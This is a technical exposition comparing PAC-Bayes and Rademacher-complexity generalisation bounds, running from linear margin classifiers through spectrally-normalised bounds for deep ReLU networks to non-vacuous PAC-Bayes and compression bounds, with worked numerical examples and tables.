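A guarantee for w itself follows from the symmetry of the noise in the score. If w errs on an example, then at least half of the draws from the posterior also err on it. The probability that w errs is therefore at most twice the Gibbs classifier's error:

L(w) ≤ 2L(Q)

This gives a bound of 0.21 in the example, close to the Rademacher figure of 0.19. The main term is √(2 ln m)·XW/(γ√m), which has √(2 ln m) where the Rademacher term has the constant 4. This factor is 4.65 in the example and equals 4 at about 3,000 examples. With more examples than that, the PAC-Bayes term is larger, and its ratio to the Rademacher term grows slowly because of the logarithm.

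A flip probability of 1/m is stricter than necessary. If we allow about 0.8% of draws to err on an example at the margin, σ can be almost twice as large, and the bound falls to 0.125.

The factor of 2 loosens the bound more when the training error is substantial. If 10% of training examples fall short of the margin, the bound can stay at 0.2 however large the sample is. Langford and Shawe-Taylor gave a second bound for this case, which counts draws with a margin below γ/2. This keeps the coefficient of the training error at 1, but it requires halving the noise, which roughly quadruples the divergence.

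*Dimensionality Dependent PAC-Bayes Margin Bound*, by Jin and Wang, gives a formula that improves on both ways of derandomising. If w misclassifies an example, a draw's margin on it is below θ standard deviations of the noise with probability at least Φ(θ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. So the true error of w is at most 1/Φ(θ) times the probability that a draw has a margin this small. Setting θ = 0 gives back the factor of 2, while θ = 1 lowers the factor to 1.19 but requires smaller noise. In the example, θ = 1 with the best σ gives a bound of 0.10. No factor below 2 on a draw's error works for every data distribution, because if all the data have a margin of exactly zero and ties count as errors, w is always wrong and a random draw is wrong half the time.

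Other methods relax the guarantee or restrict the loss. *Disintegrated* bounds, which *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) surveys, cover a single classifier drawn from the posterior, so they give no guarantee for w. If the loss is convex in the weights, the loss at w is at most the average loss over the posterior, by Jensen's inequality, with no factor of 2. This argument doesn't apply to the 0-or-1 loss, which is not convex.

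### Why the small-kl form gives 0.04

In the example, the small-kl form bounds the Gibbs classifier's error by about 0.022 and the error of w by 0.043. With the best σ, the bound on the error of w falls to 0.026.

This improvement comes from the fast rate, which does not require PAC-Bayes. Langford shows the same effect for one fixed classifier on a test set, with no prior or posterior. A classifier that makes no errors on 50,000 test examples has a true error below 0.00006 with 95% confidence, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 0.0055.

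Local and shifted Rademacher complexities also lead to fast rates, and Jin and Wang credit local complexities with a large improvement in the margin bound for boosting, which combines many weak classifiers. The difference between 0.04 and 0.19 therefore comes mostly from comparing a fast rate with a slow one. PAC-Bayes still has a practical advantage here, because the small-kl form gives the fast rate with small, explicit constants and no extra work.

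### Noise and covers

The two proofs agree because both depend on how precisely w must be specified to preserve its predictions. A cover connects Rademacher complexity to this precision. It is a finite list of score functions such that every weight vector in the ball has scores close to those of some function on the list. Let ε be the allowed root-mean-square difference over the sample. If a class contains N functions that differ from one another by more than ε, one of them will tend to match random noise well enough that the complexity is at least of order ε√(ln N / m). The complexity is at most XW/√m, so ln N is at most of order X²W²/ε². Kakade and colleagues derive this bound on ln N from a classical inequality of Sudakov, using Gaussian noise instead of random signs.

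With ε = γ, identifying a list entry with nearly the same scores as w takes X²W²/γ² nats, up to a constant. The PAC-Bayes divergence, also measured in nats, is W²/(2σ²). If the margin is t standard deviations of the noise in the score, then σ = γ/(tX) and the divergence is (t²/2)·X²W²/γ². In both bounds, the number of nats is divided by m and the square root is taken. The noise rarely flips a prediction only if t is large enough, and the resulting factor of t² is the source of the extra √(ln m) in the PAC-Bayes bound.

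Neither count depends on the number of features. With a million features and σ = 0.215, a typical noise vector has length 215, more than twenty times the length of w. But it changes the score of an input of length 1 by only about 0.2, because almost all of the noise is perpendicular to that input. The prior contains the same noise, so the noise adds nothing to the divergence. Similarly, weight differences that don't change the scores on the sample don't affect the size of a cover, because a cover compares only those scores.

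The training terms also correspond. Averaging over the noise replaces the jump in the 0-or-1 loss with a smooth curve. After this smoothed loss is doubled, an example on the decision boundary contributes 1 to the training error and an example with a margin of γ contributes almost nothing, as with the ramp loss. The main difference is that badly misclassified examples contribute nearly 2 instead of 1.

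In both proofs, the analyst makes an equivalent choice before seeing the sample. The ball in the Rademacher proof and the Gaussian prior in the PAC-Bayesian proof are both centred at the origin and treat all directions alike. If the analyst has a reference vector w₀ that does not depend on the sample, they can centre both on w₀ instead, and the distance from w₀ to w then replaces the length of w in both bounds.

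### Sparse weights and low dimensions

The agreement extends to other ways of measuring w. Suppose, as is natural for boosting, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most W₁ and no feature exceeds X in absolute value. With d features, Kakade and colleagues get a main term of 4(XW₁/γ)√(2 ln d / m). They also give a version that replaces ln d with the KL divergence between the normalised weights and a prior over the features.

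A PAC-Bayes proof can reach nearly the same bound by drawing features at random in proportion to their weights and averaging their values. For an example with margin γ, about 2(XW₁/γ)² ln m draws keep the probability that the prediction's sign flips below 1/m. The total divergence is the number of draws times the divergence of one draw, so the bound again contains an extra √(ln m). Kakade and colleagues report that their entropy bound removes a √(ln m) factor from an earlier PAC-Bayes result.

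When there are few features, the bound of order XW/(γ√m) can be far from the best available. Jin and Wang replace the divergence μ²/2, where μ = ‖w‖/σ, with (d/2)·ln(1 + μ²/d). This smaller expression is the divergence from a wider Gaussian prior. Widening the prior adds no penalty to the bound because it does not change the distribution of predictions. In the worked example with 100 features, the divergence drops from 1,082 to 156, and the doubled square-root bound drops from 0.21 to 0.08. With 100,000 features, the divergence drops only to 1,070. Under mild conditions, the new bound nearly recovers the VC bound for linear classifiers, so here too PAC-Bayes gives a bound close to one from uniform convergence.

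Jin and Wang tested the bounds on support vector machines with polynomial kernels, using twelve standard datasets. Their bound was much tighter than the older PAC-Bayes margin bound and the VC bound on the eight datasets with more than 2,000 examples. On seven of those eight, it also followed the test error closely as the polynomial degree changed. None of the three bounds was useful in practice on the four datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples.

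### A numerical comparison from 2026

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* compares the two approaches for multiclass linear classifiers. It derandomises without a margin and without the factor of 2. The true loss of w equals the true loss of the Gibbs classifier plus the difference between the two, and the same holds for the training losses. To extend the PAC-Bayes guarantee from the Gibbs classifier to w, the proof only has to bound how far that difference can vary between the sample and the distribution. It does this with a Rademacher complexity, so the resulting PAC-Bayes bound combines both approaches.

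Let k be the number of classes, A the range of the loss, ℓ its steepest slope and β the fastest rate at which its slope can change. For a σ fixed in advance, the bound on the gap is

2√2·βσkWX²/√m + 4βσ²kX²·√( 2 ln(8/δ) / m ) + A·√( ( ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2m/δ) ) / (2(m−1)) )

The first two terms are the cost of moving from the Gibbs classifier to w. They grow with σ while the divergence shrinks, so σ again has a best value. All three terms vanish as the sample grows. The paper compares this with the Rademacher bound

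2√2·ℓWX√k/√m + 4A·√( 2 ln(4/δ) / m )

The loss in these comparisons is a sum of sigmoid curves, scaled to lie above the 0-or-1 loss. The earlier finding that the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter at moderate weight limits comes from a comparison over limits from 2 to 100. It used a linear classifier trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, for 40 epochs at each limit with the cross-entropy loss. The small-kl version of the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter than the Rademacher bound at every limit shown. The paper also has a version for unbounded losses. With 100,000 examples, 50 features, δ = 0.05 and limits from 0.1 to 1, this version is tighter than the bounded one only when the weights are very small.

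Much of the PAC-Bayes bound's advantage at moderate weight limits seems to come from constants. For ten classes, inputs of length at most 1, 100,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a weight limit of 2, the PAC-Bayes formula with the best σ gives 0.23 and the Rademacher formula gives 0.45. The last term of the Rademacher formula accounts for 0.30 of that 0.45, and its large constant comes from a theorem for complexities estimated from the sample. The complexity estimate used here does not depend on the sample, so the standard theorem applies, and its smaller confidence term lowers the Rademacher bound to 0.18. The same correction lowers the PAC-Bayes bound to 0.20. With a weight limit of 10, both bounds exceed 1 with or without the correction, so they are vacuous.

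The small-kl form also helps explain the MNIST result, and the Rademacher bound in the comparison has no counterpart to it. This form expresses the loss as a fraction of its range. With ten classes and weight limits of 2 or more, the range is between about 10 and 18, so even a moderate training loss can be a small fraction of it.

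## How do both reach the same bound for deep networks?

In a deep network, a small change in one layer passes through every later layer, and each can amplify it. Two 2017 papers bounded this amplification and arrived at almost the same generalisation bound. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky) covered the network's outputs layer by layer to bound its Rademacher complexity. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro) added Gaussian noise to the weights and used PAC-Bayes.

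The networks have D layers. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Aᵢ, and between layers the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives one score per class, and the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Every input has length at most X, and h is the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer.

The bounds use three norms of a weight matrix A. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. The (2,1) norm ‖A‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The network can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most S, the product of the spectral norms of its D weight matrices.

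With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues gives for every network and every margin γ

L ≤ L̂_γ + Õ( XS/(γ√m) · [ Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]^(3/2) + √( ln(1/δ)/m ) )

where Õ hides constants and logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues prove, for a margin fixed in advance,

L ≤ L̂_γ + O( √( ( X²S²·D²h ln(Dh)·Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/‖Aᵢ‖² + ln(Dm/δ) ) / (γ²m) ) )

Both main terms contain XS/(γ√m). For one linear layer with a single output, S is the length of the weight vector, so this expression reduces to the linear bound.

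### The Rademacher proof

As in the linear case, the proof replaces the 0-or-1 loss with a ramp loss. It then bounds the complexity of the network's outputs using a cover of the possible outputs on the sample.

The proof first covers a single layer. The layer's output is a weighted sum of simple blocks, each of which sends one input feature to one unit with a plus or minus sign. There are at most 2h² such blocks. Maurey's sparsification lemma draws k of them at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and averages the draws. If b is the limit on ‖A‖₂,₁ and ‖Z‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the layer's inputs, the average has an expected squared error of at most b²‖Z‖²/k. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so about b²‖Z‖²/ε² blocks are enough for an error of ε. Counting the possible draws gives a cover of size N with

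ln N ≤ (b²‖Z‖²/ε²)·ln(2h²)

up to rounding. The PAC-Bayes argument for boosting used the same random draws to construct a posterior.

The next step is to track the errors through the network. If the cover reproduces the input of layer i with error e, the layer stretches that error to at most ‖Aᵢ‖e, and its own cover adds εᵢ. The ReLU never increases distances, so an error made at layer i is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers before it reaches the output. The earlier layers can enlarge the data that arrive at layer i, which makes that layer harder to cover. Together, these two effects contribute the product of all the spectral norms except that of layer i, which is S/‖Aᵢ‖.

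The proof then has to divide a total error of ε among the layers. The smallest cover results when layer i gets a share proportional to (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3), which is where the unusual exponents in the theorem come from. For the whole network,

ln N ≤ (mX²S²/ε²)·[ Σᵢ (‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁/‖Aᵢ‖)^(2/3) ]³·ln(2h²)

Dudley's integral, a form of chaining, applies Massart's lemma at each scale to turn this covering number bound into a bound on Rademacher complexity. Since √(ln N) is proportional to 1/ε, every scale contributes about equally, and the number of scales adds a factor of order ln m. A union bound over possible norms and margins completes the proof.

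### The PAC-Bayes proof

As in the linear case, the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero and the posterior is a Gaussian centred at the trained weights, both with variance σ² for every weight. The KL divergence between them is Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ‖_F²/(2σ²), which shrinks as σ grows, so the proof uses the largest σ that does not change the predictions.

Let Uᵢ be the noise in layer i. If ‖Uᵢ‖ is at most ‖Aᵢ‖/D in every layer, the perturbation lemma states that no output vector moves by more than

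e·X·S·Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Aᵢ‖

The PAC-Bayesian proof also tracks an error from layer to layer. The noise in layer i acts on a signal whose norm is at most X‖A₁‖⋯‖Aᵢ₋₁‖, and the later layers then stretch the resulting error. Because those layers also contain noise, each can stretch the error by a factor of up to (1 + 1/D)‖Aⱼ‖. The extra factors of 1 + 1/D multiply to at most e.

A second lemma, the margin lemma, gives a guarantee for the trained network itself. Suppose that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 at every allowed input. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

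L ≤ L̂_γ + 4√( ( KL(Q||P) + ln(6m/δ) ) / (m−1) )

The proof discards the draws that break this condition, which raises the divergence to at most twice its original value plus 2. Each remaining draw has margins within γ/2 of the trained network's. So if the trained network misclassifies an example, the draw's margin on it is at most γ/2, and if the draw's margin on a training example is below γ/2, the trained network's margin is below γ. Applying PAC-Bayes to the draws with a threshold of γ/2 therefore bounds the trained network's error. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's second bound for linear classifiers used the same threshold.

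To choose σ, the proof needs to know how large the noise matrices are. With probability at least one half, all D of them have spectral norm at most σ√(2h ln(4Dh)). A ReLU network computes the same function if one layer's weights double and another's halve, so the proof can assume that every layer has the same spectral norm β = S^(1/D). The perturbation lemma then allows

σ = γ / ( 42·D·X·β^(D−1)·√(h ln(4Dh)) )

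Substituting this into the divergence gives the main term of the theorem.

The prior must not depend on the trained weights, but this σ depends on β. The proof therefore repeats the argument for a grid of values of β and takes a union bound. About D·m^(1/(2D)) values are enough, because the bound holds trivially when β is extreme. If β is very small, no training example can reach the margin, and if it is very large, the bound exceeds 1.

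### Why both bounds contain the product of spectral norms

In both proofs, a relative error of size t in one layer can change the output by about XSt. The predictions stay the same if this change is small compared with γ, so both proofs have to specify each layer to a relative precision of about γ/(XS). As in the linear case, the number of nats this takes grows as the inverse square of the precision, here (XS/γ)².

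The product S is a worst-case bound on how much an error can grow as it passes through the layers. The error grows by the full factor S only if each layer turns it into the direction that the next layer stretches most, and neither proof accounts for whether this happens in a trained network.

Some dependence on S is unavoidable in the Rademacher approach. Bartlett and colleagues show that a ReLU network can compute any linear function whose weight vector has length r, using matrices whose spectral norms multiply to at most 2r. If the inputs all have length X, the Rademacher complexity of all networks with product at most S is therefore at least a constant times XS/√m. They give no matching lower bound for the other factors in their theorem.

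### A worked example

Suppose a network has five 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrices. Each matrix A has spectral norm ‖A‖ = 2 and ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² = 10. The inputs have length 1, and each of the m = 60,000 training examples has a margin of at least 10.

The product S is 2⁵ = 32, so XS/γ is 3.2. Dividing by √m gives 0.013, so the bound looks promising so far.

The remaining factor in the Rademacher bound depends on the (2,1) norm. If the weights are dense and every unit's incoming weight vector has the same length, then ‖A‖₂,₁ = √h·‖A‖_F, so the ratio ‖A‖₂,₁/‖A‖ is √(1,000 × 10) = 100. The sum over five layers gives 5^(3/2) × 100 = 1,118. The corresponding factor in the PAC-Bayes bound is D√h·√(5 × 10), which is also 1,118. Both main terms are 14.6 before logarithms and constants, so both bounds are vacuous.

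The constants make both bounds much looser. With the values in the proofs, and before the final union bounds, the PAC-Bayes term is about 5,500 and the Rademacher term about 88,000. The PAC-Bayes proof guarantees the predictions only if the noise added to the weights has a standard deviation of no more than 0.00003, which is about half a percent of a typical weight (about 0.006).

A bound based on the VC dimension, which depends on the number of parameters, is almost as tight in this example. Its main term is about Dh/√m, or 20, again without logarithms and constants. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that a norm-based bound can improve on this only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as low rank or many similar units. For matrices of independent random weights, ‖A‖_F²/‖A‖² would be about 250 instead of 10, and the spectral bounds would rise to 73.

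### Where the width factor comes from

The PAC-Bayes theorem contains a factor of h that the linear bound lacks. It arises because the margin lemma requires the noise in the weights to be harmless at every allowed input at once. In a single layer with one output, noise with standard deviation σ in each weight changes the score of a given input by about σX, but it changes the score of the allowed input that points in the same direction as the noise by about σX√h.

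The linear proof only needed the noise to be harmless at each input with high probability, so different draws could fail at different inputs. This allowed σ = γ/(X√(2 ln m)), whereas the margin lemma allows only about γ/(4X√h). In the earlier linear example, with 1,000 features, the smaller σ raises the divergence from about 1,100 to about 800,000, and the bound becomes vacuous. The Rademacher theorem avoids this problem for one output, because ‖A‖₂,₁ is then the length of the weight vector. Its bound also depends only on the size of the training inputs, not the size of all possible inputs.

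Relaxing the lemma would not automatically remove the factor from deep networks. Noise in a hidden layer disturbs all h units, so the disturbance has length proportional to √h even for one fixed input. The perturbation lemma assumes that later layers stretch all of it by their full spectral norms. A sharper analysis would also have to use the fact that a random disturbance seldom points in the most-stretched direction. The Rademacher bound also contains √h when the weights are spread evenly over the units, as the worked example shows.

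### When the two bounds differ

The first preprint of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues used ‖A‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of A; the final version uses ‖A‖₂,₁ instead. Neyshabur and colleagues compared their result with that preprint for layers with equal norms, so the comparison reduces to ‖A‖₁ against √h·‖A‖_F.

Either bound can be smaller, depending on how sparse the weights are. If all the weights have similar magnitudes, ‖A‖₁ is about h·‖A‖_F, and the preprint's bound is √h times the PAC-Bayes bound, or 462 instead of 14.6 in the worked example. If each unit has about one significant weight, the two bounds are similar. If each matrix has only 100 equal nonzero weights among its million entries, ‖A‖₁ is 10·‖A‖_F, and the preprint's bound drops to 4.6.

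The final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound removed the case in which PAC-Bayes was better. The (2,1) norm is never larger than ‖A‖₁ or √h·‖A‖_F, and the way the theorem combines the layers is never worse than the PAC-Bayes sum. Bartlett and colleagues can therefore derive the PAC-Bayes bound from their own, up to logarithmic factors. Neyshabur and colleagues added a note to their paper calling the new bound "strictly better" than theirs, but they say the two match when every hidden unit has the same norm. The difference is largest when a few units have most of the weight. If only ten of the 1,000 units in each layer of the example had nonzero weights, the Rademacher term would fall to 1.5 and the PAC-Bayes term would stay at 14.6.

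This ranking ignores constants. In the dense example, the explicit constants and logarithms favour PAC-Bayes by a factor of 16.

Bartlett and colleagues also let the analyst choose reference matrices Mᵢ in advance and measure ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ instead of ‖Aᵢ‖₂,₁. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, they suggest the identity matrix. Ledent, Alves and Lei compare these matrices to a PAC-Bayes prior in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025). The network's initial weights are another natural reference, and *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses them in its Rademacher analysis.

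### AlexNet with true and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested whether their complexity measure at least rises with the difficulty of the data. They trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random labels. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same step size throughout and no weight decay or other regularisation.

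A bound that depends only on the architecture gives the same value for both runs, but the product of spectral norms differed between them. This product correlated closely with the gap between test and training error, while the Euclidean norm of all the weights did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed that growth.

The margins alone were also uninformative, because their distributions looked similar for true and random labels. The researchers then divided each margin by the network's spectral complexity, which is the product S times the correction factor in their theorem. These normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels.

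In the same comparison, normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task. With random labels, MNIST had slightly smaller normalised margins than CIFAR-10. Judged by its margins, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on it was large. Adding weight decay made little visible difference to the margins, which fits its small effect on test error.

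These experiments support the PAC-Bayes bound nearly as well as the Rademacher bound. Bartlett and colleagues plotted their results with ‖A‖₁ and found negligible differences with the (2,1) or Frobenius norm. However, the results concern relative size, and the paper does not use the bound to certify an error rate.

### Which factors has later work removed?

Bartlett and colleagues asked whether their theorem could be proved using Rademacher complexity alone, without a cover. The main alternative to a cover is peeling, which removes one layer at a time from the Rademacher average and takes out a norm for each. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes this method. The resulting bound has no explicit width factor, but in the version that Ledent and colleagues describe, it contains the product of Frobenius norms, which is larger than S. In the worked example, this increases the bound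 by less than the width factor does, and the main term is 9.2. With ten layers instead of five, the peeling term would be 100 times the spectral one.

On the PAC-Bayes side, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise differ between directions in weight space. They describe the network's response by a sensitivity matrix M, chosen so that noise u changes the outputs by at most the length of Mu. They then choose the covariance of the noise to minimise an upper bound on the divergence, which gives

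σ²·( I + c·MᵀM )⁻¹

where c is proportional to the sum of the squared weights divided by γ². The posterior therefore has less noise in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive.

The simplest choice of M treats all directions within a layer alike. It removes the factor ln(Dh) from the 2017 bound but replaces h with h², because it uses the Frobenius norm of a noise matrix, about σh, instead of the spectral norm, about 2σ√h. Yi and colleagues describe the result as tighter for deep networks and looser for wide ones. In practice it is almost always looser. Even at a width of 10, the new expression is smaller only if the network has more than 2,200 layers.

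Their low-rank version is more promising. At a given input, a network with K outputs responds, to first order, to at most K directions of noise in each layer, and the bound has K in place of h ln(Dh). In the example with ten classes, the main term falls from 14.6 to 1.5, but it is still about 250 with the constants in the proof.

The proof of this version has two gaps. It drops the higher-order terms of a Taylor expansion, and it uses one set of K directions per layer although the relevant directions change with the input. The margin lemma requires directions that work for all inputs, but with one layer and one output, the only relevant direction is the input itself. The width factor may well be removable, as it is for linear classifiers, but this argument establishes the bound only approximately.

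Yi and colleagues also adapt the framework to other architectures. For residual networks, each factor ‖Aᵢ‖ becomes ‖Aᵢ‖ + 1, so five layers of spectral norm 2 give a product of (2 + 1)⁵ = 243. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, the bounds use norms of the filter instead of norms of the full matrices. One convolutional proof moves a Fourier transform through the ReLU, which is only approximately valid. The other appears to omit a factor of about h, because it counts each filter weight once when the weight appears about h times in the matrix. All these bounds keep a product over layers, and the paper gives no numerical values for them.

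Ledent and colleagues call the 2017 bounds "largely vacuous by large margins". They reduce the influence of the product by using the observation that training tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. In each layer, their covering argument interpolates between counting the parameters of a low-rank matrix and bounding its norm. An index p controls the interpolation, and the bound grows as S^(p/(p+2)). At p = 0 the product disappears, leaving a term of order D√(hr/m) for matrices of rank r. Other versions of their bound replace the worst-case growth through the earlier layers with the largest observed activations.

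The product has proved hard to remove in general, and *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) notes that most norm-based results still depend on it. For transformers, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) removes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of layers L. Under limits on the spectral norms, with or without limits on the ranks, the dependence on depth falls from C^L·L^(3/2) to √L. The new bound scales better with depth, but it is not necessarily smaller for every network.

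Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, combine the two approaches. Their starting theorem fixes a prior over predictors and considers a ball of radius ε around the trained one. Up to constants and a small confidence term, the gap is at most

ε + √( ln(1/p)/m )

where p is the prior probability of the ball. In PAC-Bayes terms, ln(1/p) is the divergence of the prior restricted to the ball. In covering terms, it is at most ln N if the prior is uniform over the N entries of a cover at scale ε. The same quantity thus plays the part of the divergence and of the covering number, and it can differ from one predictor to another.

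For deep networks, Li and Xu bound this quantity by the effective rank of the features entering each layer, roughly the number of directions in which those features vary appreciably. Their informal bound has no product of norms:

gap ≲ √( (1/m)·Σᵢ (hᵢ + hᵢ₋₁)·rᵢ )

Here hᵢ is the width of layer i and rᵢ the effective rank of its input features. They report that the effective rank falls during training and often falls as networks get larger. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective rank near zero. Their unconditional theorem, however, uses a measure of the features that depends partly on the unknown data distribution. A version that uses only the sample requires that the important feature directions can be identified from it, and they leave showing when this holds as an open problem.

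The table shows the values these formulas give for the worked example, assuming ten classes, weight matrices of rank 10 with equal singular values, and features of effective rank 10. All values omit constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Main term, with r = K = 10 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Dh/√m | 20 |
| Both spectral bounds of 2017 | (XS/γ)·D^(3/2)·√(hr/m) | 15 |
| Peeling | (XS/γ)·√(D·r^D/m) | 9.2 |
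| PAC-Bayes with equal sensitivity in all directions | (XS/γ)·D^(3/2)·h·√(r/m) | 462 |
| PAC-Bayes with low-rank sensitivity (approximate) | (XS/γ)·D^(3/2)·√(Kr/m) | 1.5 |
| Rank of the weights | D·√(2hr/m) | 2.9 |
| Effective rank of the features | √(2Dhr/m) | 1.3 |

None of the values is below 1, even with the constants left out. The last would fall below 1 if the average effective rank were less than 6, but it would still not be a guarantee, because it omits the constants.

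Ledent and colleagues describe a norm-based PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks that is non-vacuous (below 1) in several cases. Its main term contains Frobenius norms without an extra factor of the width. The bound covers only two smooth activation functions, and it uses training error averaged over a posterior. Ledent and colleagues say that derandomised versions bring the width factor back.

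## When does only PAC-Bayes give a useful number?

If a class of networks can fit random labels, a Rademacher bound over the whole class is vacuous. PAC-Bayes can still give a useful number for such networks if the posterior stays close enough to the prior. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first such bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Later bounds are much smaller, but most apply to a modified network or use part of the data as a test set.

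### Networks that can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained networks with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Stochastic gradient descent reached a training error near zero, and the networks also did well on new images. When the researchers replaced the labels with random ones, the same procedure again reached a training error near zero, though it took a small multiple of the original computing time.

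In binary classification, if the lowest training error a hypothesis class can reach on random labels is e on average, then R̂ = 1/2 − e, and the main term of the Rademacher bound is 1 − 2e. A class that can fit any labels has e = 0, so its complexity is the maximum, 1/2, and the main term is 1.

Dziugaite and Roy repeated the experiment with a network of 471,601 parameters and 55,000 images. After 120 epochs of training on random labels, the network misclassified only 0.7% of the images. The main term for this architecture is therefore about 0.986 or more, whatever labels the network trains on. A Rademacher analysis can do better only by covering a smaller class that includes the network trained on true labels but excludes most networks that fit noise.

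### The bound of 2017

Dziugaite and Roy split MNIST into two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one to three hidden layers for 20 epochs, then built a Gibbs classifier around each trained network. Its posterior is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for every weight.

They chose these means and variances by minimising a version of the PAC-Bayes bound with gradient descent, starting from the trained weights. Each step draws one network from the posterior, computes its logistic loss (a smooth substitute for the training error), and adjusts the means and variances to reduce the sum of this loss and the square-root complexity term. As in the proofs for linear classifiers, more noise lowers the divergence but can raise the training error, so the optimisation adds the most noise to weights that have little effect on the loss. An older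 method by John Langford and Rich Caruana measured the network's sensitivity to each weight separately. That doesn't work for large networks, because most weights have almost no effect on their own.

The prior is a Gaussian centred at the network's random initial weights, which do not depend on the data. Its variance comes from a grid fixed in advance, and the union bound over the grid adds only about a dozen nats. A prior centred at zero gave much worse bounds. Dziugaite and Roy attribute this to symmetry. Reordering the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, but the divergence still includes the information needed to specify the order that training produced. For 600 hidden units, this can add as much as ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats. The initial weights already determine an order, and training is unlikely to reverse it.

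The table shows the results. All error rates are for the Gibbs classifier, and each bound holds with probability 0.965.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Training error | Test error | KL divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,601 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1 of 1,200 | 943,201 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
| 2 of 300 | 326,101 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
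| 2 of 600 | 832,201 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 2 of 1,200 | 2,384,401 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 3 of 600 | 1,192,801 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 1 of 600, random labels | 471,601 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | vacuous |

The headline figure of 0.161 is the largest p for which kl(0.028, p) is at most 0.094. That limit is the sum of 5,144 nats divided by 54,999 (this version of the theorem uses m − 1), which is 0.0935, and the logarithmic terms, which add about 0.0005. The square-root form would give 0.245.

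For random labels, Dziugaite and Roy report 1.352, which is the square-root complexity term alone, √(201,131/109,998), without the training error. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, this gives only the trivial bound of 1.

The divergence for random labels is 39 times as large as for true ones. Some increase is unavoidable because the true error on random labels is 0.5, so the PAC-Bayes theorem implies that a posterior with a training error of 0.112 almost always has a divergence of at least about 18,800 nats. The Gaussian posterior's divergence was more than ten times that, which suggests that independent noise in each weight is an inefficient way to describe what a network has learned. Dziugaite and Roy note that a better optimum for random labels would not have fit them and would have had a divergence of almost zero.

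### Compression and learned priors

With a continuous prior, the posterior must keep some spread. Compression bounds avoid this by using a discrete prior. The analyst fixes a code for networks before seeing the data and gives a network with a K-bit description a prior probability of about 2^(−K). A posterior concentrated on that network has a divergence from the prior of about K ln 2 nats, plus a small term for encoding K itself. The guarantee covers the single deterministic network produced by compression, not the original.

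Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) used this approach to get non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet. A comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists their MNIST bound for a compressed LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, as about 46%. The network's test error was about 1%.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues (2022) shortened the description by training within a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounding the coordinates to a few levels. In the same comparison, their error bounds are 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. Guessing gives an error of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100, so all three bounds are informative. The compression is extreme, since even with no training errors, a bound of 11.6% from 60,000 images requires a description of at most about 1.3 kilobytes.

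A data-dependent prior reduces the divergence in a different way. The learner trains a network on part of the data, centres the prior on the trained weights, and computes the bound on the remaining examples. The theorem still applies because the prior doesn't depend on those examples. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) combined learned priors with posteriors trained to minimise the bound. Göring and colleagues report that this work obtained a bound of about 2.3% for a fully connected network on MNIST, compared with a test error of about 1.4%.

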